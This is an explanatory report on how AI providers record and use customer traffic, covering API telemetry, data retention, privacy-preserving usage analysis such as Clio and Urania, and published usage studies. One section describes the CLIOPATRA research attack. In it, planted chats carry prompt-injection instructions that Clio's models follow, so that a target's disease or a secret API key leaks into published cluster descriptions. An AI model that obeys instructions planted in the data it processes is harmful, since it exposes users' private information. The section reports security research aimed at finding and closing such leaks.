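# How AI companies use data on customer traffic in capability, evaluation and product decisions

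## What a model provider can see of its customers' use

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known as model providers, build large AI models and sell access to them. People and businesses send text, code or images over the internet to a model in a data centre and receive an answer. Every request and answer passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can record both.

Deployment telemetry is everything a provider records about the use of its models: the text, the facts surrounding each request, users' reactions, and whatever the provider computes from these. Much of its value comes from recording production traffic, meaning requests from real users, whereas a laboratory's test prompts are guesses at what users will ask. A provider can use this data to test or train a new model, catch misuse, or decide what to build and sell next. Customers have reason to care how it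 is used, because what they type may include trade secrets or client files.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a law firm runs a tool that reviews contracts. A lawyer uploads a draft supply agreement and asks which clauses look risky. The tool has no model of its own, so it sends the request to a provider through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to communicate with a model.

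Each API request carries a secret key that identifies the account. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, usage counts towards a particular organisation and project, and each reply includes a unique request ID, the processing time in milliseconds and the customer's remaining allowance of requests and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The customer can also attach its own ID to a request. OpenAI logs this ID so that support staff can later check whether and when a request that timed out arrived.

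OpenAI's client library, ready-made code for calling its API, adds details to requests that a developer may not expect. A developer debugging API calls reported in the forum thread *System data* that the library was sending the operating system, processor type and Python version. Users could overwrite these values one at a time, but had no single setting for all of them. OpenAI's code change *feat(client): send X-Stainless-Read-Timeout header* (2025) shows that the library also has a header for the number of automatic retries, which lets the server distinguish a first attempt from a retry.

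The provider also receives the text itself, which in the law firm's case consists of the standing instructions that the firm's developers wrote, the contract and the lawyer's question. Automated classifiers score such text for signs of misuse. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for API use, which may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is necessary to prevent harm. It separately stores "application state", the data that some features need to work. One of its main interfaces keeps responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and another keeps whole conversations until the customer deletes them. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, a published format for interfaces of this type, shows the kind of data that a stored response carries besides the answer, such as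 labels that the developer chose, an identifier for safety monitoring and the limit on tool calls.

A tool call is model output that directs other software to do something, such as search the web or open a file. Who sees the result depends on where the tool runs. If the provider runs it, the provider may also keep the working files. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a retention period of up to 30 days for data from its code-execution tool. If the law firm runs a tool that searches its own archive of old contracts, the provider receives only the passages that the firm's software sends back for the model to read. If the tool belongs to a third company, that company's retention rules apply to the data it receives.

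The provider sees much less of what happens after it returns an answer. The lawyer may paste the suggested clause into the draft, rewrite it or throw it away, but that happens inside the firm's software. An ordinary API request does not report it, so the provider gets only indirect signs. A correction ("no, the cap excludes data breaches") appears in the text of the next request. If the lawyer starts again from scratch, the provider receives a near-copy of a request from two minutes earlier.

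A provider can collect explicit ratings more easily from products it runs itself. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. It sometimes asks how the session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company records the user's rating without a transcript, and also records when the user chooses "Dismiss". Someone trying to improve the product can tell from a rating that a session went badly, but not why. A second question asks permission to look at the session. If the user agrees, Anthropic receives the conversation and the raw session log and keeps them for up to six months. Users can also send a full conversation, including code, with a feedback command, and Anthropic keeps it for five years.

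### Content, metadata and derived data

The lawyer's evening looks quite different depending on which part of the record one holds.

Customer content, meaning inputs and outputs, would reveal nearly everything, including the other party's name, the price and the clause that worries the firm. It would also include the firm's standing instructions, which may be worth more than any single contract because they could be a checklist built from years of reviews.

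Usage metadata is the information about a request other than its text. Someone with only the metadata might see a law firm's account send sixty very long requests a night for four nights and then stop. They could reasonably guess that a deal had closed, without seeing any names or contract clauses. The metadata might also show that the firm had moved to a cheaper model in March, or that a tenth of its calls were failing. Across thousands of accounts, it would show which industries are growing.

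Some data that a provider does not count as customer content can still reveal how a customer works. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. This includes the structured output schema, a template the customer supplies to tell the model which fields to fill in. A contract tool's template might have fields called "uncapped indemnity" and "change-of-control trigger", and anyone reading it would learn a fair part of the firm's method without seeing a contract. OpenAI's option to store data in a chosen region does not cover system data. Anthropic caches such templates for up to 24 hours after their last use and tells healthcare customers to keep patient details out of them.

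Derived data is the summaries, labels, clusters and statistics that the provider computes from the other data. For the law firm, it might include the label "contract review, supply agreement" and a misuse score near zero. One such label reveals little, but the provider can keep it longer than the text it came from. Under some customers' agreements, Anthropic does not store inputs or outputs, except to comply with the law or address misuse, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

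De-identifying data protects it less than people tend to assume. It removes names, account links and similar identifiers from records, but the ideas can remain. If someone takes the parties' names out of the supply agreement, the ingenious indemnity formula is still there to read. When Claude Code users agree to share session transcripts, Anthropic strips out known patterns of API keys and access tokens (codes that let software into an account) before upload, but leaves source code, file contents and the rest of the conversation as they are.

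Records without names can still point to one person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, made by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code that is always the same for the same input. If a law firm does this, the identifier doesn't contain a lawyer's name, but all of one lawyer's requests carry the same code. The purpose is to let OpenAI and the firm trace misuse to one user, with less risk of disrupting access for everyone else.

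### How the access route changes the view

A provider sees the most when people use its chatbot or app under consumer terms, because it runs the interface as well as the model. The default data rules are also looser for these users. When the model-improvement setting is on in a Free, Pro or Max account, Anthropic trains new models on the account's data and keeps that data for five years. When the setting is off, it keeps the data for 30 days.

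Commercial customers, meaning businesses and developers under commercial terms, mostly use the direct API or business plans. The provider sees their requests but not the products that generate them. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic has a similar rule for commercial accounts. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives a standard retention period of 30 days for API customers, but according to its API documentation, conversation content is not kept by default, except for certain strong models. These statements are difficult to reconcile, so a careful customer would check the contract.

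Coding agents let a provider see still more, whatever the terms. An agent reads files, runs tests and checks what failed, so its requests can include a company's source code and an ongoing record of its bugs. By default, Claude Code also sends Anthropic data on speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths, and sends error reports to Sentry, an outside service. The web version copies the whole code repository to a machine that Anthropic manages. Customers can also keep their own detailed log. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains how to export records of which tools an agent called, how long each step took and where it failed, but those records go to a destination the customer chooses.

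When customers use a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may see none of their traffic. AWS's *Data protection* describes how this works on Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company's service for renting models. AWS copies the developer's software into an account that AWS owns and runs. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers inside it. Microsoft makes a comparable promise for the OpenAI models it hosts on its own cloud, Azure. In these arrangements, AWS or Microsoft holds the traffic and checks it for abuse instead of the developer.

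Customers who use a model through a cloud company can't tell from that alone what the model's provider can see, because the same model can be offered under different arrangements. Microsoft names Anthropic as the operator and data processor for Claude on its Foundry platform. InfoQ (2026) reported that content flagged by automatic safeguards could leave Azure for review by Anthropic, and quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Claude on Foundry over the data arrangements. Google Cloud sells two versions of Claude, one that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages.

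The rules also change quickly. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic to use that model. AWS's *Data retention* still lists the sharing option but now says it has no effect. It says AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it, but does not pass any of it on.

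Even when a customer's text stays on the cloud platform, the model's provider may receive other information. In *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft reserves the right to give a model's publisher the customer's contact details and volume of use. When Claude Code runs on Bedrock, its usage metrics and error reports are off by default, but before it fetches a web page it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check, unless the customer has disabled the check. If the law firm's agent opened the other party's website, Anthropic would learn which site it was, though not which page.

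Zero data retention, or ZDR, is the strictest of the common arrangements. The provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. It still receives them, as it must in order to answer, and its software can still score them while they are in memory. There are exceptions as well:

- Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years.
- OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.
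- Features that need storage, such as batch jobs and uploaded files, fall outside the arrangement, and Anthropic generally does not block a ZDR customer from using them.
- A programmer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account is not covered by the employer's ZDR, as Anthropic warns.
- Some of the strongest models require retention by default.

Under ZDR, the provider would no longer store most of the law firm's contracts, but it would still keep account records, billing data and safety scores.

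### Four uses, and how little providers disclose

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and where it fails. In a hypothetical case, a provider that knew how many customers send it long contracts could hold back a new model that missed more indemnity clauses than the old one. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that without information on actual use, it is hard to know how to evaluate a system at all. Microsoft offers a feature that saves a customer's live inputs and outputs so that the customer can build test sets from them.

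Training on customer data changes the model itself. Anthropic does this with data from consumer accounts that have the setting that allows it turned on, but not with transcripts that users share after rating a session. Misuse detection can lead a provider to restrict a customer's account. Microsoft may slow down or suspend an account when automated review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse. AWS can suspend an account that ignores its enquiries, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

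Product strategy covers what to build, what to charge and whom to approach. Microsoft says it passes on contact details and usage volume so that the publisher can contact customers about the model. A provider might use similar figures to decide whether to enter the contract review business, which is the decision the law firm's software supplier would fear most. One stored conversation could serve all four uses, so purpose limits are important. These rules forbid using data collected for one purpose, such as safety, for another.

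Providers do not disclose most of what they do with this data internally. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found an average of 40.69, down from 58 the year before. (More than half of the indicators were new, so the two averages are not directly comparable.) Usage data was among the most opaque topics. One indicator is whether a developer discloses its main sources of usage data for building its model. It belongs to a group of 34 on which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three points. A low score is evidence that a company discloses little, not that it has done anything wrong, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such gaps as a general problem for policymakers, who lack information that developers hold.

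Legal duties to disclose have helped only a little so far. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reproduces one response, which lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This description does not show which users or products the data came from, or how much there was. Evidence on the four uses therefore has to come from papers that companies chose to publish, contracts and disputes. Contracts set out what a company may do but seldom what it does, and in the disputes one side has an interest in the answer.

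## How conversations are turned into usage statistics, and whether private facts leak

A provider's staff could not read a million conversations, and a company that promises confidentiality would not want them to. Providers therefore have models read the conversations and report only what large groups of conversations have in common. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider can afford to repeat the analysis whenever it has a new question.

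### From chat log to named cluster

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can draw conversations directly, so that each one counts equally, or draw single model replies and keep the conversation each reply belongs to. Drawing replies favours long conversations because they contain more replies, so the two methods can give different figures for the same traffic. For its first study of general use, Anthropic drew a million conversations from Free and Pro accounts over eight days in October 2024. Analysts can also use a model to screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation concerns the US election.

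A small, cheap model then reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Each answer is called a facet. Facets include the language of the conversation and the user's overall request, which the model describes in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns. Ordinary code computes facets that need no judgement, such as the number of messages.

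To sort the requests by meaning, Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents a point in space. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby points. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and an algorithm called k-means places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A large run can have thousands of groups. Anthropic doesn't publish its values of k, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

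A larger model receives 50 summaries from inside each cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description that fit the first set but not the second. To keep thousands of titles manageable, the model proposes broader headings, merges duplicates and files each cluster under the heading that fits best. It repeats this until a few dozen top-level headings remain.

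Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model is told to omit private details when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a cluster of conversations. Clio also discards any cluster with too few conversations or separate accounts. Finally, another model rates the cluster descriptions from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (entirely general) and removes those that contain private information.

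To see how the minimum sizes work, suppose the sample has ten conversations and the embedding has two numbers instead of 768.

| Summary of the request | Account | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Review an indemnity clause | A | (1, 2) |
| Find risky clauses in a supply contract | B | (2, 1) |
| Explain a limit on liability | C | (1, 1) |
| Redraft a termination clause | A | (2, 2) |
| Compare two drafts of a lease | D | (3, 2) |
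| Summarise a licence agreement | E | (2, 3) |
| Check a contract for missing definitions | F | (3, 3) |
| Stop a lithium glaze from cracking | G | (8, 9) |
| Adjust a kiln schedule for a lithium glaze | G | (9, 8) |
| Find a substitute for lithium in a glaze | H | (10, 10) |

With k set to 2, the centres settle at (2, 2) and (9, 9). Suppose the rule requires at least five conversations from at least four accounts. The contract cluster has seven conversations from six accounts, so Clio publishes it under a title like "Review and redraft contract clauses". The glaze cluster has three conversations from two accounts, so Clio leaves it out of the report. A reader who knows the sample had ten conversations can still work out that three are missing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges this problem. If a table of 100 conversations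 lists 70% as "low" frustration and 29% as "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high".

These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. When it uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. This safety use also covers some API traffic, whereas the published research left out business customers.

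### How far to trust the counts

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on conversations whose topics they already knew. They had Claude write 19,476 of them, spread evenly over 15 languages and covering 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it put 84% in the right category.

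The test was easier than real use in two ways. Claude both wrote and sorted the chats, and real conversations are messier. Clio was also given the 20 correct categories. When it had to generate its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technical troubleshooting.

Anthropic's reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. In a separate check of 5,904 assignments of real conversations to clusters, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

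All of these figures concern the topic of a conversation. Anthropic never validated answers to questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, and it now warns researchers not to cite the figures for such questions. A model asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation will find a fault every time, however small. The model is also told to prefer cluster names that describe harm clearly, so a name can sound worse than a typical conversation in the cluster. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a conversation about three subjects goes into only one. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories instead to measure how common something is.

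### What the privacy tests found

For the privacy audit, Anthropic used a model to rate text at three stages on the same scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 means that the details might narrow the subject down to a few thousand people, and Anthropic counted only 1 and 2 as private. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information by this measure, as did 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all of the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower. (The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in the text and 25,000 in its list of runs.)

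The result depends on how accurately the model rates privacy. Anthropic tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details inserted by people and models, and it classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that the model detects a stray name or address, but weaker evidence that it detects details that identify someone only in combination, because the model that rates the text may miss the same details as the model that wrote it.

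Anthropic has since let outsiders use the tool, which it renamed Anthropic Insights on 24 August 2026, according to an update on the announcement page, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). In a pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose questions for Anthropic to run on about 250,000 consumer conversations. The researchers saw only the clusters and counts. Anthropic's staff read every cluster first, redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, and published the rest.

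Before publication, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated the project's distinctive phrases. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

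### What a mathematical guarantee adds

An audit covers only the methods that the auditors try, so if they find no leaks, the data may be safe or they may have missed a method that works. A mathematical guarantee limits what anyone can learn by any method, including ones nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold and the software is correct.

The standard guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It compares two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra record, here one conversation. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every pair of such datasets and every set of possible outputs E,

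$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, one conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 5, about 150 times as likely. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit.

A fixed minimum size, like the one in the glaze example, cannot satisfy this definition. Suppose the minimum is five and a cluster holds exactly five conversations. The report includes the cluster, but would omit it if one conversation were removed. Ignoring any randomness in the models, the probability that the cluster appears drops from 1 to 0, which no value of ε allows. Someone who already knew about four of the conversations would learn that the fifth exists.

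Adding random noise to each count before publishing it solves this. Suppose the noise is a whole number z, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). If the true count is seven, publishing "nine" requires z = 2. If one conversation is missing, the true count is six and publishing "nine" requires z = 3, which is less likely by a factor of e^ε. A reader who sees "nine" therefore learns very little about whether that conversation was included.

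Applying this to written summaries is difficult, because nobody can add noise to a sentence in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues gave this as the reason why Clio has no formal guarantee. *Urania*, by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025), describes a system that gets around the problem. A clustering algorithm with added noise finds the cluster centres, and the system then adds noise to the cluster sizes and uses them to choose which clusters to keep. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the description, so that model never receives a conversation or a summary of one. Even if the model picking keywords doesn't follow its instructions, a conversation can contribute at most five words from the list to a description.

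Liu and colleagues measured how much topic coverage Urania loses by protecting privacy. They ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chats and checked how many of the topics in the copy's summaries also appeared in Urania's. Each ε total below is the sum of the values for the separate steps.

| Setting | Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply the odds | Topic coverage |
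|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 150 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. These multipliers are worst cases, and real leakage is usually much smaller. Even so, the settings that kept most of the topics offered almost no formal protection.

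Judge models preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary system's 62–70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge model scored the summaries separately. Urania's summaries can also lose a lot of detail. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary system wrote "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania wrote "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

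The trade-off can be much better with far more data, because the noise needed for a given ε does not grow with the number of conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. The published statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the odds of any result by at most about 4%. Random sampling helped, because an outsider could not tell whether a given conversation was in the data. The study still produced roughly 800 clusters with fairly specific titles, such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing".

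The privacy guarantee in both Google studies covers each conversation, not each person. ε adds up across a person's conversations, so for someone with a hundred conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 4, and the odds can change by a factor of about 55.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

Liu and colleagues also tested for leaks, using sets of about 100 invented chats. Half of the sets included one sensitive chat, and the researchers used a simple detector to try to identify those sets from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. The second score is only weak evidence that Clio is nearly safe without noise, because the detector had access only to the output.

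*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack in which the attacker also adds conversations to the data. The attacker knows a little about the target and writes chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together. The planted chats also contain instructions that the pipeline's models may follow as if they came from the operator, a technique called prompt injection. If the attack succeeds, the published description of the cluster includes the target's private fact.

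The researchers ran a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and mixed 100 invented medical chats into 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to work out which of 47 diseases the person had. According to the paper's abstract, the attack worked on up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision. That figure comes from running Clio on Qwen, a family of open models, without tuning Clio's instructions for them. With Claude models, the attack gave a confident answer for 17% of the chats, and all of those answers were right. When the attacker had to guess in every case, the best version of the attack was right 39% of the time, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone.

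The success rate fell as the dataset grew. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could confidently identify the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's real samples are larger still. The risk to a typical user looks small, but the attacker could be sure of the answers they did get.

Across four families of models, the attack produced 163 cluster descriptions that revealed a target's disease. In the most damaging result for Clio, its last layer of protection, a privacy-checking model, flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top rating of 5, on the grounds that age and gender are common facts and that the descriptions contained no names. The 98% score on inserted details could not rule out this kind of failure.

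The attack also worked on business data. It recovered the secret API key from 56 of 100 invented requests to build an app for a named company. However, the requests included an instruction for the model to reproduce the key exactly, which made a leak more likely.

Urania resisted the attack better. At ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right only 15–51% of the time, depending on the model, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the description. At ε = 50, they were right 58–100% of the time. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both Urania and the attack, so the comparison is not independent, but the paper includes the prompts, and anyone with similar models can repeat it.

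Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic discusses planted conversations without naming the paper and calls such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic reveals the sampling dates only after a study ends, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted chats would also have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic and then get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues replied that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that some malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of messages.

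Sampling is Anthropic's strongest argument. If a study draws one conversation in a thousand, the target's chat has a 99.9% chance of being left out, and planting more chats does not change that. The Imperial College audit supports the claim that the published data is safe against people who only read it, but it does not settle the dispute, because its specialists received finished clusters and could not plant anything.

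Other providers' systems have had less testing. Annamalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as stripping identifying details, sorting chats into fixed categories and publishing only results that cover at least 100 users. A planted instruction can do much less harm when the categories are fixed, because there is no free text for it to corrupt, but rare combinations of labels could still identify someone.

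### Protecting people and protecting methods

A summary that identifies no one can still reveal how a business works. Suppose 90 lawyers at different firms use a chatbot to check supply agreements, and many of them look for the same risk, a change-of-control clause that removes the cap on an indemnity. A published Clio cluster could be titled "Check whether change-of-control clauses remove indemnity caps". It would name no lawyer, client or firm, but anyone building a contract tool could learn from it what to check for.

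Anthropic does give companies some protection. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, it promises to preserve "customer confidentiality" as well as individual privacy, and a start-up's name counts as private on the rating scale. Anthropic's list of harms to prevent includes linking a recognisable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product. These protections depend on someone being able to identify the organisation, but a method is valuable to a competitor even when nobody knows whose it was.

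Differential privacy does not cover this either. If 90 lawyers make the same check, removing one conversation barely changes the result, so the guarantee allows the check to appear. The definition was designed to let common patterns through, because the statistics are meant to report them. Minimum cluster sizes also count accounts, not employers, so 60 lawyers at one firm, each with a personal account, could form a publishable cluster by themselves. Anthropic's pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API data, which reduces this risk but does not cover employees who use their own accounts for work.

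The Gemini study shows that usage statistics can contain a lot of commercial information even under a very strict privacy guarantee. Its clusters cover jewellery shown on models, packaging design and product photos on white backgrounds, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues report which techniques people in each line of work ask for. Relatively few requests for logos and marketing material involved a brand that Gemini recognised, which the researchers took as a sign that some users were developing new ventures. A company deciding what to sell to small retailers could use these findings without knowing who any of the retailers were, though a customer's contract may restrict such use of derived data.

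Anthropic recognises that aggregate statistics about its own business have commercial value. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that publishing Claude's most common uses could harm the company by helping its competitors, but that they published them because they thought the public should know.

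## What published usage studies show about tasks and failures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published large studies of what people do with their models. The results differ even on the share of use that is programming, mostly because the studies cover different customers and count different things. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several of them, warns against treating any one collection of conversations as generic "AI use".

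### What people ask chatbots to do

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT covered about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to HBS AI Institute. None of the researchers saw the messages. One of them, the Harvard economist David Deming, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the analysis left out minors. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that over 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. According to Towards AI's report on the study, practical guidance and writing each accounted for 28%, and looking for information accounted for 21%. Coding accounted for only 4.2%.

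On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in February 2026, about eight times OpenAI's figure for programming. OpenAI counted messages about programming, while Anthropic matched conversations to the tasks of an occupational group, but this difference probably explains only part of the gap. Programmers are a much larger part of Claude's audience, so a company that planned a general chatbot from Claude's figures would overestimate demand for help with code.

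*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, covers 14.65 million interactions with the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and the Gemini API from 6 to 19 April 2026. Only 14% of the conversational use was for work. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21% of the occupation's tasks. For work such as design or testing hypotheses, people tried to hand over a whole task in fewer than 10% of conversations.

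Iscenko and colleagues conclude that their data does not support claims that AI is about to automate white-collar work on a massive scale. But they could not see the content of paid API requests, so the task figures leave out businesses that pay to build Gemini into their own software. The study also omits Google's office products and its coding agent. If companies are automating work with Gemini, much of it probably happens in traffic the researchers could not examine.

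### Delegation through the API

Anthropic has published the most about business use, in a series of reports called the Economic Index. The reports classify interactions as automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, or augmentation, where the user and the model work on the task together. The January 2026 edition covered a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

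TechInformed reported that 52% of Claude.ai conversations counted as augmentation and 45% as automation. Among API records, 75% counted as automation. API use was also more often for work, at 74% of records compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations, a figure that MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) cites from the same edition. API use was somewhat more concentrated too, with the ten most common tasks accounting for almost a third of API traffic and nearly a quarter of consumer use, according to iAfrica.

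An earlier edition, from September 2025, found a similar gap, with automation at 77% in the API and about 50% on Claude.ai. Coding was the most common use in both, but Anthropic found that API customers did more coding and office administration, while Claude.ai users did more writing and education.

Anthropic counts "edit this email… make it more casual" as automation because the user only gives feedback on a task that Claude carries out. Someone who sends five rounds of corrections could therefore appear under automation, although most people would call that working together.

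Every request from the law firm's contract tool would also look like full delegation, even if a lawyer rewrote each answer. The 75% figure is good evidence of how customers' programs prompt Claude, but weaker evidence that nobody checks the work.

In the edition covering 5–12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) also found that coding continued to shift from collaborative use on Claude.ai to automated use through the API, and that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic. An analyst who saw only Claude.ai data might think customers were losing interest in coding, when many had started doing it through other software. Augmentation rose slightly in both Claude.ai and the API.

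For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with a small continuous sample, which made short-lived changes visible. About 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, were personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have overstated how common tax questions usually are.

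The same edition rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the coding agent, than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of work. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

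Even among conversations with Sonnet, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher, so the gap isn't only due to its users choosing the strongest models more often. This is useful to a provider because it suggests that changing the software around a model can change how much work people hand to it. But the gap may also exist because people who choose a coding agent are already more willing to delegate.

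### Requests, tokens and customers

Suppose one customer sends 900,000 requests to label a support ticket, and 1,000 other customers each send 100 coding requests. Each labelling request uses 200 tokens, and each coding request uses 20,000.

| What the analyst counts | Labelling | Coding | Labelling as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| Tokens | 180 million | 2 billion | 8% |
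| Customers | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

All three shares are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The 90% matters for setting limits on the number of requests, the token share for buying computing capacity, and the last row for deciding which customers to interview. Reporting only that labelling is "90% of usage" could lead a product team to build for a single customer.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on Codex, its agent for coding and office work, shows how large this effect can be. It compares people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff. The data run to 11 June 2026 and cover everyone who had used either ChatGPT or Codex.

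| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Among engineers on business plans, Codex produced 26.8% of the output tokens in the average engineer's use, but 88.3% in all the engineers' use combined. The combined share is higher because heavy Codex users account for more of the tokens. Suppose three engineers each get 1,000 tokens from ChatGPT and a fourth gets 27,000 from Codex. The average of their individual Codex shares is 25%, but Codex produced 90% of the tokens. Among legal staff, the actual figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Reporting only the larger figure would give the impression that legal staff had widely adopted Codex, when most had barely used it.

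Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. The sample was a random 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users sent at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did.

Some of this large rise could come from heavier use alone, so it does not show that the typical request became ten times harder. The measure counts users who sent at least one such request in a month, so people who send more requests are more likely to be counted. If every request had a 1% chance of being an eight-hour task, a user with 10 requests would have about a 10% chance of sending one, and a user with 30 would have about a 26% chance. The sample also excludes business accounts, where the hardest work may be.

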